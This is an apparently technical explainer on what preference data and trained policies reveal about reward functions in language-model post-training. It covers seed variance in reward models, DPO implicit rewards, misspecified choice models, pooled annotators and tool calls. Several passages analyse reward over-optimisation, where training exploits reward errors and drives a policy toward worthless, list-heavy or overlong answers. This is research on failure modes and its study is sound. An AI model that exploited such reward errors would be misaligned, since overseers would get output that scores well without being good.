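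Comparisons determine the outcome rewards of $N$ responses, up to the prompt constant, only if chains of compared pairs connect them all. This takes at least $N-1$ pairs, so a dataset with one pair per prompt determines at most one difference per prompt. If only one person judged the pair, the data don't determine that difference either, because the Bradley–Terry likelihood of a single judgement keeps rising as the gap between the two rewards widens, and an unrestricted fit would make the gap infinite.

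A reward model still gives a finite score to every possible response. For responses that nobody compared, the score depends on how the network generalises, which in turn depends on its architecture, starting weights and training details.

### What a finite sample determines

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, besides potential shaping, the reward can change freely on events of probability zero. In theory, this second kind of change is impossible for text, because a soft-optimal policy gives every response positive probability if its reference policy does.

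Even when every response has positive probability, a finite sample can miss rare ones. A response with probability $p$ is missing from $n$ independent samples with probability $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. If a model writes some response once in a billion attempts, a million samples will miss it 99.9% of the time. An analyst who sees only those samples then can't tell whether the response's reward is average or terrible.

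An assumption about the form of the reward can fill such gaps. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as length and the number of sources cited, and only the weights are unknown. Each weight applies to every response, so common responses provide information about rare ones. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses estimates of the weights from $n$ demonstrations by a soft-optimal expert. If the true reward has the assumed form and the dynamics are deterministic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's policy and the learned one is about $d/(2n)$ for large $n$. With 1,000 features and 100,000 demonstrations, that is 0.005. Earlier guarantees shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so reducing the bound tenfold took a hundred times as much data instead of ten times. The paper also proves that no estimator of the weights can converge faster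 than the $1/n$ rate in this setting.

Deterministic dynamics also make the reward easier to estimate. One standard method picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. Another picks the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy. For a single prompt, both methods have the same solution on any finite sample. With random transitions, their objectives differ by a term that reflects lucky and unlucky transitions in the sample, and maximising the likelihood can become a much harder, non-convex problem.

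The guarantee for the weights holds on average over the expert's own responses. The paper measures the weights' error in a norm based on the curvature of the training objective. For text, $\beta$ times the squared error in this norm equals the variance of the error in the outcome reward over responses that the expert would write to the same prompt. A typical error is therefore about $\beta\sqrt{d/n}$, or 0.1 in the example with $\beta=1$. But a typical error of 0.1 corresponds to a variance of 0.01, and a response with probability one in a million could have an error of 100 without adding more than that to the variance.

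Such a large error can arise only from a feature, or combination of features, that hardly varies among the expert's responses. The theorem excludes features that don't vary at all, and it requires more demonstrations when the least variable combination varies less. If the true reward doesn't have the assumed form, the learned policy approaches only the best policy that form allows.

### Equally good fits can disagree

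Neural networks don't work from a fixed list of features, so even a change of random seed can alter their scores for new responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each of three tasks, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

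On held-out data of the same kind as the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpful dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points). But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 new responses, they gave the highest score to different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Each model also scored its own top responses higher than the other models did. Models that shared its pretraining seed overrated those responses too, which suggests that part of the disagreement came from pretraining, before the networks were trained on any comparisons.

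How a program computes the reward also matters. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model that used the same starting network, comparisons and loss. An *explicit* reward model computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while an *implicit* one uses the log ratio from DPO.

In a controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Random guessing would have ranked 50% correctly, so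 the implicit models had learned to prefer disagreement whenever the wording was new.

Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how one training step changes the score of a response outside the training data. In an explicit model, the score rises if the response's internal representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. These representations largely encode meaning, so paraphrases have similar ones. In an implicit model, the step raises the probability of the tokens in the preferred response. The probabilities at each position must sum to one, so other tokens become less likely there, including those that a paraphrase would use.

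In a simplified case, every response is a single token and training adjusts only the network's last layer, which has a separate weight vector for each token. Each comparison then changes only the vectors of the two tokens compared. For any two tokens outside the training data, the gap between their log ratios stays at zero, so accuracy on such pairs stays at exactly 50%, the same as guessing, however long training continues. DPO's main theorem shows that an implicit reward can represent any outcome reward up to the prompt constant, so the problem is which reward training produces.

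The paper also tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data. Accuracy depended on how the test responses differed from the training data.

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
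| Mathematics | Same kind as in training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on mathematics, explicit and implicit models were equally accurate on held-out data. On another mathematics dataset, the explicit models were nearly perfect and the implicit models were close to guessing. But after training on chat, explicit models did worse than implicit ones on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues don't explain why.

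They did show that an implicit model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, which rules out one popular explanation for the weakness of implicit models. They trained implicit and explicit models to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit models were right 99.3% of the time and the explicit ones 98.0%, but the implicit models produced no correct routes. This is possible because the implicit reward is based on a log ratio, which measures change relative to the reference policy. Raising a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion adds $2.3\beta$ to its implicit reward, but the model will still almost never write it.

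### Why optimisation exposes the gaps

A reward model with rare errors may be good enough for ranking ordinary responses. Using it for training is riskier, because training makes the responses it overrates more common.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers to some prompt is worthless, but the learned reward scores the worthless answers 10 points above the others, which are all equally good. A random pair of answers would include a worthless one about once in 5,000 tries, so a test on such pairs would almost never reveal the error. A dataset of 5,000 answers to this prompt would have a 61% chance of containing no worthless ones. Training multiplies the odds of a worthless answer by $e^{10/\beta}$. The soft-optimal policy gives worthless answers 1.5% of the time at $\beta=2$, 69% of the time at $\beta=1$, and almost always at $\beta=0.5$. Low error on the reference policy's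 answers therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour after training.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the loss from training on an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with $1/\beta$. They also derive an exact formula for the result. Let $R$ be the learned reward and $R^*$ the true one. For any prompt, training on $R$ changes the expected true reward by

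$$\mathbb E_{\pi_R}[R^*]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R^*]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(R^*,\;\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{R/\beta}]}\right),$$

where $\pi_R$ is the soft-optimal policy for $R$. The right side involves only the reference policy, so engineers who can measure $R^*$ on a sample of its responses can estimate the effect of training in advance. The estimate converges to the correct value as the sample grows, but a small sample has the same coverage problem as before. In the example, a sample with no worthless answers would predict that training changes nothing.

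Errors in the reward matter most among the responses it ranks highest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show this with a model in which each response has a true quality between 0 and 1, spread evenly over the reference policy's responses. The learned reward has the same even spread but may put the responses in the wrong order. If a response with learned score $u$ has true quality $q(u)$, the soft-optimal policy beats a random response from the reference policy with probability

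$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

The weight $e^{u/\beta}$ is largest for the highest scores. At $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of responses gets 63% of the total weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%. The table shows the formula's results for a correct reward and for two rewards that each reverse the order of half the responses.

| Learned reward | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
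|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 58% | 90% | 99% |
| Worst half reversed | 57% | 90% | 99% |
| Best half reversed | 56% | 60% | 51% |

With light optimisation, all three look about equally good. With strong optimisation, reversing the worst half does almost no harm, but reversing the best half removes nearly all the benefit of training.

The reference policy rarely writes the best responses. Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of rewards based on rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged which response in each pair was better. The rubric-based rewards matched its judgements on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, with ties counted as errors. After GPT-4.1 refined each rubric to distinguish between four pairs of excellent responses, agreement rose to 49.2% on the stronger model's pairs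 and 68.9% on the weak model's.

The refined rubrics also worked better in training. On medical questions, they raised the trained model's win rate against a strong opponent from 21.7% to 31.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so part of the gain may reflect bias in its judgments. But scores on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria from experts, also rose, from 0.30 to 0.33.

### Models that agree can share an error

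If several reward models fit the data but disagree about a new response, the data may not determine that response's reward. To account for this, engineers can average the models' scores or lower the score where the models disagree.

Eisenstein and colleagues tried several such rules. The median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if the models' prompt constants differ, so the researchers first added a small training penalty that pulled the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. On Reddit summaries, they used the largest reward models to pick the best of many samples. Summaries picked by single models beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% when they shared a pretraining seed and 90% when their pretraining seeds differed.

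Averaging didn't remove errors that all the models shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were in list format, so the labels showed no general preference for lists. After reinforcement learning on the averaged reward, about half of the model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

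This agrees with Monteiro Paes and colleagues' proof that averaging more and more reward models recovers the results of the true reward if the models' errors average out to zero. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share. Models can therefore agree even when the data don't determine the reward, though disagreement can reveal that it is undetermined.

### Collect new comparisons during training

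Engineers don't have to rely on the original data. They can sample from the model as it changes, ask people to compare the new responses, and update the reward model. In the example with $\beta=1$, about seven in ten of the trained model's answers are worthless, so the labellers would notice almost immediately. The new data cover the responses that training has made common, whose scores now matter most.

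This works much better for overrated responses than for underrated ones. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers is excellent, but the learned reward scores it 10 points below the rest. At $\beta=1$, training reduces its frequency to about one in 220 million. Labellers who see only the model's output will almost never see it, so its reward stays wrong. New comparisons can also leave the reward badly wrong for responses that the current model never produces. These errors do little harm while the model's outputs stay the same, but they matter if someone uses the reward to train a different model or to describe what the labellers value.

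Collecting fresh human feedback takes more human labour in every round, and training may have to wait for the labels. Zhang and colleagues call it the standard remedy for over-optimisation, but say it is slow and expensive.

Using responses from a stronger model is an easier way to cover high-quality answers, but they differ from the trained model's own answers in style as well as quality, so a reward model may learn to recognise the style. Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 such responses to 5,000 of the model's own, and the resulting Bradley–Terry reward model was no better at guiding training. They note that other teams have succeeded with up to 20 million examples. Rubrics avoid some of this problem because their criteria can leave out style.

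Another option is to identify which features of a response people's preferences really depend on. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which two methods can do this. The first requires a measurement of the misleading feature, such as length, and enough variation in it. The second uses several labellers whose judgements depend on different features, and keeps only the features that all of them use. It requires that every labeller care about all the genuine features and that no misleading feature influence every labeller. If every labeller favours longer answers, this method will treat length as a genuine part of quality.

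### Start from chosen prefixes

Some responses are rare only because their opening is rare. Someone who can make the model continue from a chosen prefix can supply that opening instead of waiting for the model to produce it. This is easy for text because the dynamics are known and deterministic, so the same tokens always recreate the same state. In many other environments, returning to an earlier state is difficult or impossible.

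Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, calculates how much this helps. Suppose two models behave identically except after certain prefixes, and a response generated from the prompt reaches one of these prefixes with probability $\rho$. After $q$ responses, the total variation distance between the two models' records is at most $q\rho$. If $\rho$ is one in a billion, an observer can learn almost nothing from a thousand responses about which model produced them. The bound holds even if the observer sees the full next-token distribution at every step, because those distributions are identical until the response reaches a prefix where the models differ.

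For example, a model might have a hidden sequence of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 10. As long as the text so far matches the sequence, the model picks the correct next token half the time and each of the other nine about 5.6% of the time. After one wrong token, all ten are equally likely at every later step. If two such models have sequences that differ only in the last token, a response can help distinguish them only if its first 49 tokens are correct. By Rege's bound, telling the models apart two thirds of the time takes at least 190 trillion responses. An observer who can choose prefixes can instead sample the first token repeatedly, add the most common one to the prefix, and repeat this for each later token. Recovering the whole sequence with 95% confidence this way takes 4,650 single-token samples.

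Identifiability also depends on what the observer can see at each prefix. Rege constructs models that have the same most likely token after every prefix but different runners-up. An observer who sees only the top token can't tell these models apart, but one who sees repeated samples or the logits can.

The same gap appears in post-training. Rege considers a difficult prompt with only one rewarded response. The beginning of this response is known, but the reference policy rarely generates it. If the learner can start samples from prefixes it chooses, it can find the exact soft-optimal policy with one reward measurement and a number of samples that grows slightly faster than linearly with the response's length. If every sample must start from the prompt and the number of reward measurements is fixed, the required number of samples grows exponentially with length.

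An analyst who can see the trained and reference policies' token probabilities after any prefix can check the trained model's implicit reward on any response, even one the model would never write. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the response's tokens under each policy and calculates the exact log ratio of the two products. This solves the coverage problem one response at a time, so the analyst still has to decide which of the $10^{500}$ responses to check. It also doesn't determine how the reward is divided among the tokens.

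Preference data benefit less. Engineers can generate continuations of a rare opening and show them to labellers, which adds comparisons where the original dataset had none. But a human still has to judge each comparison, and someone must first suspect that the opening matters.

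## Check the assumptions about the chooser and the environment

An analyst who knew the exact probability of every response would still need a choice model to infer rewards from them. If the choice model is wrong, more data won't correct the error.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes about the chooser's rule are harmless. In their setup, the chooser follows one rule, but the analyst assumes another and finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed rule. Under their stricter test, the mistake is harmless if this reward always ranks policies by expected return in the same order as the true reward does.

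### The temperature and the reference policy

Suppose the reference policy answers some prompt with response A 90% of the time and response B 10%. Training at $\beta=1$ changes this to 60% and 40%. The log ratios are $\log(0.6/0.9)=-0.41$ for A and $\log(0.4/0.1)=1.39$ for B, so B's reward is 1.79 higher, even though the model still writes A more often. The table shows what an analyst would infer from the same model under other assumptions.

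| Assumed temperature | Assumed reference policy | B's reward minus A's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 90% A, 10% B (correct) | 1.79 |
| 2 | 90% A, 10% B | 3.58 |
| 0.5 | 90% A, 10% B | 0.90 |
| 1 | 50% A, 50% B | −0.41 |

A wrong temperature multiplies every difference by the same positive number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a chooser with a plain entropy bonus, this is the only mistake about the chooser that the soft-optimal model is robust to.

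The scale still matters if someone trains with the inferred reward. An analyst who assumed $\beta=2$ and then trained the reference policy on the inferred reward at $\beta=1$ would get a model that writes A 20% of the time instead of 60%.

A wrong reference policy changes the differences themselves. If the analyst assumes $\tilde\pi$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the inferred reward is

$$\hat R(x,y)=R(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\tilde\pi(y\mid x)}$$

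plus a prompt constant. In the last row of the table, the extra term adds 0.59 to A and subtracts 1.61 from B, which is enough to reverse their order.

It is easy to use the wrong reference model when post-training has several stages. Suppose the first stage trains $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$ on reward $R_1$ at temperature $\beta_1$, and the second trains $\pi_1$ into $\pi_2$ on $R_2$ at $\beta_2$. The log ratio of $\pi_2$ to $\pi_0$ is then $R_1/\beta_1+R_2/\beta_2$, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. To recover $R_2$ alone, the analyst needs $\pi_1$ as the reference.

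Sampling settings can cause a similar error. Many programs sharpen a model's probabilities before sampling, for example by squaring and rescaling them. The model above would then write A 69% of the time. An analyst who took that figure for the model's own probability would calculate B's lead as 1.39. The error is more than a change of scale because squaring doubles the true difference and also counts the reference policy twice.

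### Training that stops early

Soft optimality describes the end point of training, and real training may stop before reaching it. Suppose the reference policy writes A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Give each response its own adjustable logit. Plain gradient ascent on the expected reward changes the logit of response $y$ at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\big(R(y)-\bar R\big),$$

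where $\bar R$ is the average reward, here 0.11. The initial rates are −0.099 for A, 0.080 for B and 0.019 for C. After a short run, B's log ratio is therefore higher than C's, and an analyst who assumed soft optimality would rank B above C. C has the higher reward, but the model writes it so rarely that training has hardly changed it. A departure penalty wouldn't help at first, because its gradient is zero while the model still equals the reference policy.

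Other training rules distort the inferred reward less when training stops early, so what an analyst can infer from an unfinished run depends on the algorithm. If every step raises each logit in proportion to that response's reward, then after a total step size of $\eta$ the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\eta R)$. This is the soft-optimal policy at $\beta=1/\eta$, even though training used no penalty, so stopping early changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

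An analyst who doesn't know the details of the algorithm may still know how far training fell short of the best possible value of its objective. As shown earlier, this shortfall is $\beta$ times the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the soft-optimal policy. Suppose that in the two-response example, training stopped when the model wrote A 75% of the time, with a shortfall of at most 0.05. The soft-optimal policy must then write A between 60% and 87% of the time, so B's reward is between 0.3 and 1.8 higher than A's. The bounds are much wider for rare responses, because a large change in their rewards hardly affects the divergence.

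If the analyst knows only that training raised the expected reward, the data give a single inequality. With two responses, that inequality is enough to tell which is better. If training moved the three-response model from 90%, 9% and 1% to 80%, 18% and 2%, the analyst can conclude only that A's reward is lower than a weighted average of the other two, with B weighted nine times as heavily as C. Either B or C, but not both, could still be worse than A.

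Assuming strict optimality is riskier still. Skalse and Abate prove that this model tolerates no mistakes, even if the analyst only wants to know which policies are optimal. A strict optimiser never takes an inferior action, so the analyst would treat every slip as an optimal action.

### Whether people judge rewards or decisions

Comparisons of fragments reveal per-token rewards only if people judge each fragment by the sum of the rewards inside it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) argues that people instead judge how good the decisions were. In one of its examples, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both total −2, but most people would presumably prefer the steps towards it.

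Their alternative is *regret*, the return that the agent gives up by departing from the best policy. For a segment of $n$ steps with deterministic transitions,

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t+V^*(s_n)\Big],$$

where $V^*$ is now the value under the best policy, with no entropy bonus. The regret of a single step is minus its advantage under that policy. In the example, the steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, two for the wasted steps and two for the steps back.

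To test the idea, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost 1 or 2. The participants then compared pairs of short drives. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Each model's score is the average negative log probability it gave to preferences it hadn't been fitted to, so lower is better. A coin toss scores 0.69, summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual choices was about 57% for the regret model and 54% for summed reward, so neither model predicts individual judgements well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the drive that left the van better placed.

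Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences, but with large samples both models led to it. These participants knew the rewards and rules of a small grid, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people who judge text.

The two models agree when people compare complete responses to one prompt. Knox and colleagues note that the models coincide when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end. The starting value then cancels, and there is no later value to count after the last step. Comparisons therefore still determine the outcome reward up to the prompt constant, whichever model describes how people judge.

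The models differ for fragments. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the analyst fits summed reward, the fitted numbers are advantages, which the analyst mistakes for rewards. This happens because both models add up a number for each step and compare the sums. The table shows this for the two-token example with a penalty for starting with *a*.

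| | First a | First b | a after a | b after a | a after b | b after b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True per-token reward | −5 | 3 | 5.47 | 5.47 | −3.33 | −5.53 |
| Fitted "reward" | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.20 |

The fit would return the second row for every division of the outcome reward, so comparisons of fragments would no longer reveal the division. (If all the compared fragments have the same length, the fit also leaves one constant undetermined.) The fitted numbers are fine as a training signal, because in each response they add up to the outcome reward minus $V^*$ of the prompt, which leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. But an analyst who read them as the annotators' rewards would think that starting with a earns more than starting with b, when it earns 8 less.

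Estimation errors can make the confusion harmful in environments with loops. If the fitted numbers around a loop add up to more than zero, an agent that treats them as rewards will go round it forever. In 1,080 runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared using the fitted function as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action. The results differed in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which method would do better in 73 of them. Text has no loops, so the only danger there is the bias towards long or short responses described earlier.

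Comparisons between prompts are also less informative if annotators judge by regret. An annotator who prefers a medical answer to a poem may mean that the answer is closer to the best possible answer than the poem is to the best possible poem. The data then identify $R(x,y)-V^*(x)$, which is zero for the best response to every prompt, so they can't determine the true prompt constants.

In conversations, regret may describe the usual training method better than summed reward does. Developers commonly fit a score for each reply and then train the model to maximise the score of its next reply, as if the conversation ended there. If the score is a reward, this method ignores later turns, so it can undervalue a clarifying question that might receive little reward by itself but lead to a much better answer. If annotators judge by regret, the score accounts for later turns, and maximising it one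 reply at a time is correct. Knox and colleagues regard this as the more consistent interpretation. This interpretation requires annotators to recognise good decisions, which is harder when they know less about the subject than the model does.

### Judgements pooled from different people

Most preference datasets combine the judgements of many people. A judgement may depend on something the dataset doesn't record, such as the annotator's expertise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such influences *hidden context*.

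Suppose 70% of annotators are patients, who prefer the reassuring answer about the mole 80% of the time, and 30% are doctors, who prefer it 1% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the reassuring answer's reward is 1.39 higher than the alternative's for patients and 4.60 lower for doctors. In the pooled data, people prefer it 56% of the time, which implies a reward 0.25 higher. That gap matches neither group's, and it also differs from the average of the two gaps weighted by group size, which is −0.41. Pooling averages probabilities rather than rewards, so a stronger preference among doctors would barely change the pooled result, because their probability is already 1% and can't fall below 0.

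With more than two responses, the pooled reward can also depend on which other responses the dataset contains. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, all without error. If every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards satisfy

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(R_i-R_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}P(i\succ j)$$

for each response $i$. The left side is larger for responses with higher rewards, so the fit ranks responses by their average win rate, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The fit therefore ranks B above A, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Without C in the dataset, A would rank first.

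An analyst can detect the problem from such data. If one Bradley–Terry reward produced all the judgements, the log odds of A over C would equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Here the log odds of A over C are 0.41 and those of B over C are infinite, so no single reward fits. With only one pair per prompt, the analyst can't make this check.

An 80–20 split between two answers might come from people who all waver or from people who never waver but disagree. Asking the same people the same question again would help show which. If nobody wavers, the 80% measures how many people prefer the more popular answer, not how much better they think it is.

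### Behaviour without a known planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an analyst can infer from behaviour without assuming anything about the choice model. They call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a *planner*. The analyst sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward.

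A commuter who takes the train every day may like the train and choose well, hate the train and always pick the worst option, or have no preferences and follow a habit. In general, any reward fits any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Watching the commuter in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since such a planner can specify what to do in all of them. If someone acts on the commuter's behalf, then whatever they do, some reward that fits the data makes their loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

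Scientists often deal with this kind of freedom by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes both, and argue that it doesn't single out the true pair:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Adding a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward gives a program for the behaviour itself.
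2. A few more instructions turn the behaviour into a trivial pair. For example, the reward can be 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. The trivial pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair.

If a planner and a reward fit a person's behavior, the negated reward also fits when paired with a planner that negates its input. This adds only two negations to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite.

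The true pair is probably more complex than the trivial ones because it has to specify the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, so their argument applies only to languages that can express the steps above briefly.

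Fairly weak assumptions about the planner restore much of the lost information. Suppose people prefer one response to another with probability $F(R_1-R_2)$, where $F$ is an unknown function that increases with the reward gap and equals one half at zero. This rules out the reversed reward, and also the zero reward unless people are evenly split on every pair. It also gives information about the relative sizes of the gaps. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, the two gaps must be equal, whatever $F$ is. With enough responses of different quality, such comparisons can determine the reward up to its unit and zero point.

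Skalse and Abate show that an incorrect model of the chooser can be good enough for some uses. If the analyst assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour, but the chooser follows another rule that gives every action positive probability and the best actions the highest probability, the inferred reward still has the correct optimal policies. This result doesn't cover the model that wrote A 60% of the time although B had the higher reward, because a reference policy can make an inferior response the most likely one.

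Behaviour can't confirm even these weak assumptions, because the reversed pair predicts the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions and point out that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient. In a language model's training run, the developers know much of the planner because they have the training code, but they have no such access to how their annotators make choices.

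### Small mistakes and large errors

In 2022 Skalse and Abate also proved that assuming a wrong discount factor or transition rule can lead to a reward with different optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even if the assumed values are close to the true ones, the inferred ranking of policies may not be close to the true ranking, contrary to what they had presumed.

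The later paper measures how far apart two rewards are. It removes the parts of each reward that shaping and redistribution can change, rescales what is left to a standard size, and takes half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unless actions have no effect on what happens next, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be at or near 0.5, no matter how close the assumed discount factor is to the true one.

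Shaping terms cancel only under one discount factor, as in the earlier example with a factor of 0.95. Suppose the true factor is 1, the analyst assumes 0.99, and the fitted reward gives the text "a" a value of −1,000. The undiscounted totals for aa and ab are then 10 too low, which puts them below ba and bb. Using log ratios as the per-token rewards prevents this error because it sets every value to zero.

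Skalse and Abate also prove that rewards at almost the maximum distance can produce almost identical policies. At $\beta=1$ and with a uniform reference, the policy chooses A 50.25% of the time if the reward favours A by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it favours B by 0.01. Each figure is 0.25 percentage points from an even split, and the standard error takes 40,000 samples to shrink to that size. The measure treats these two rewards as opposites because it ignores their size. On the original scale, confusing them loses at most 0.01 reward per response. The theorem is therefore most worrying when someone rescales the inferred reward or optimises it strongly.

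### Text that the model doesn't write

When Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as known and deterministic, they mean the tokens that the model adds. Many models also call search engines, run programs and talk with users, and the replies become part of the text. The earlier results still apply when a model calls a calculator, because the same call always returns the same answer, but not when it calls a search engine that sometimes fails.

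Suppose a model can answer a question from memory or call a search tool, which returns a useful page half the time and an error the other half. Assume the model can write only one thing after each result. The reference policy is equally likely to search or answer from memory, $\beta=1$, and the trained model searches 80% of the time. The average reward after searching must then be 1.39 higher than the reward for answering from memory, which we can set to 0. All three rewards below meet this condition.

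| Reward after a useful page | Reward after an error | Predicted searches if the tool works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 0 | 92% |
| 1.39 | 1.39 | 80% |
| −7.23 | 10 | 0.4% |

The first row rewards helpful answers, the second rewards searching regardless of the result, and the third rewards errors. This is the redistribution over successor states that Skalse and colleagues define, which deterministic dynamics ruled out. Because the text records the search result, the ambiguity can also appear as different rewards for what the model writes afterwards. Behaviour no longer determines the difference between two returns, so weak identifiability fails, as it did in Kim and colleagues' random environment.

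The formula for returns shows exactly what is missing. If $L_t$ is the log ratio, times $\beta$, of the $t$-th token that the model writes, the return of a complete transcript is

$$G=V^*(s_0)+\sum_t L_t+\sum_{\text{calls}}\Big(V^*(s')-\mathbb E\big[V^*(s')\big]\Big),$$

where $s'$ is the text after the tool's reply and the expectation is over the possible replies. The last sum measures how lucky the replies were, and the policy doesn't determine it. Transcripts that received the same replies to the same calls have the same luck, so behaviour still determines the differences between their returns. An analyst who applies the formula must leave out the tool's tokens. The model can assign them probabilities, but it didn't choose them.

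Human comparisons can distinguish the three rewards if people judge by total reward. They would prefer the transcript with the useful page to the one with the error 94% of the time under the first reward, 50% under the second and almost never under the third. People who judge by regret would be indifferent in all three cases, because the model made the same decision in both transcripts and only its luck differed. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way and that training or interface design can influence which they choose. Annotator instructions should therefore specify whether a sensible search that failed counts against the response.

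The analyst may also have the wrong probabilities for the tool. Extreme rewards that fit the assumed probabilities can have a very different average under the true ones, as with sun and rain earlier. Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the probabilities can cause this. But if the analyst knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, an error of one percentage point shifts the average by at most 0.2.

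Users are harder to model than search engines, since nobody knows the probabilities of their replies, which may differ between training and use. A model trained with simulated users who always answer clarifying questions may ask many of them. That behaviour doesn't show how much the reward favours the questions themselves rather than the answers they lead to. When the model interacts with other programs, the text may not contain the whole state. Two transcripts can be identical up to some point while the files on the computer differ, so that the same command gives different results.

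Tokenisation creates the opposite situation, in which several action sequences produce the same text. A model might write "doctor" as one token or as "doc" followed by "tor". Annotators see only the letters, so both versions should have the same outcome reward. If we treat the letters as the state, both paths reach the same state, so a bonus for the single token alone is no longer potential shaping. We still can't determine how the reward is divided among tokens, because each unfinished text can have any potential.

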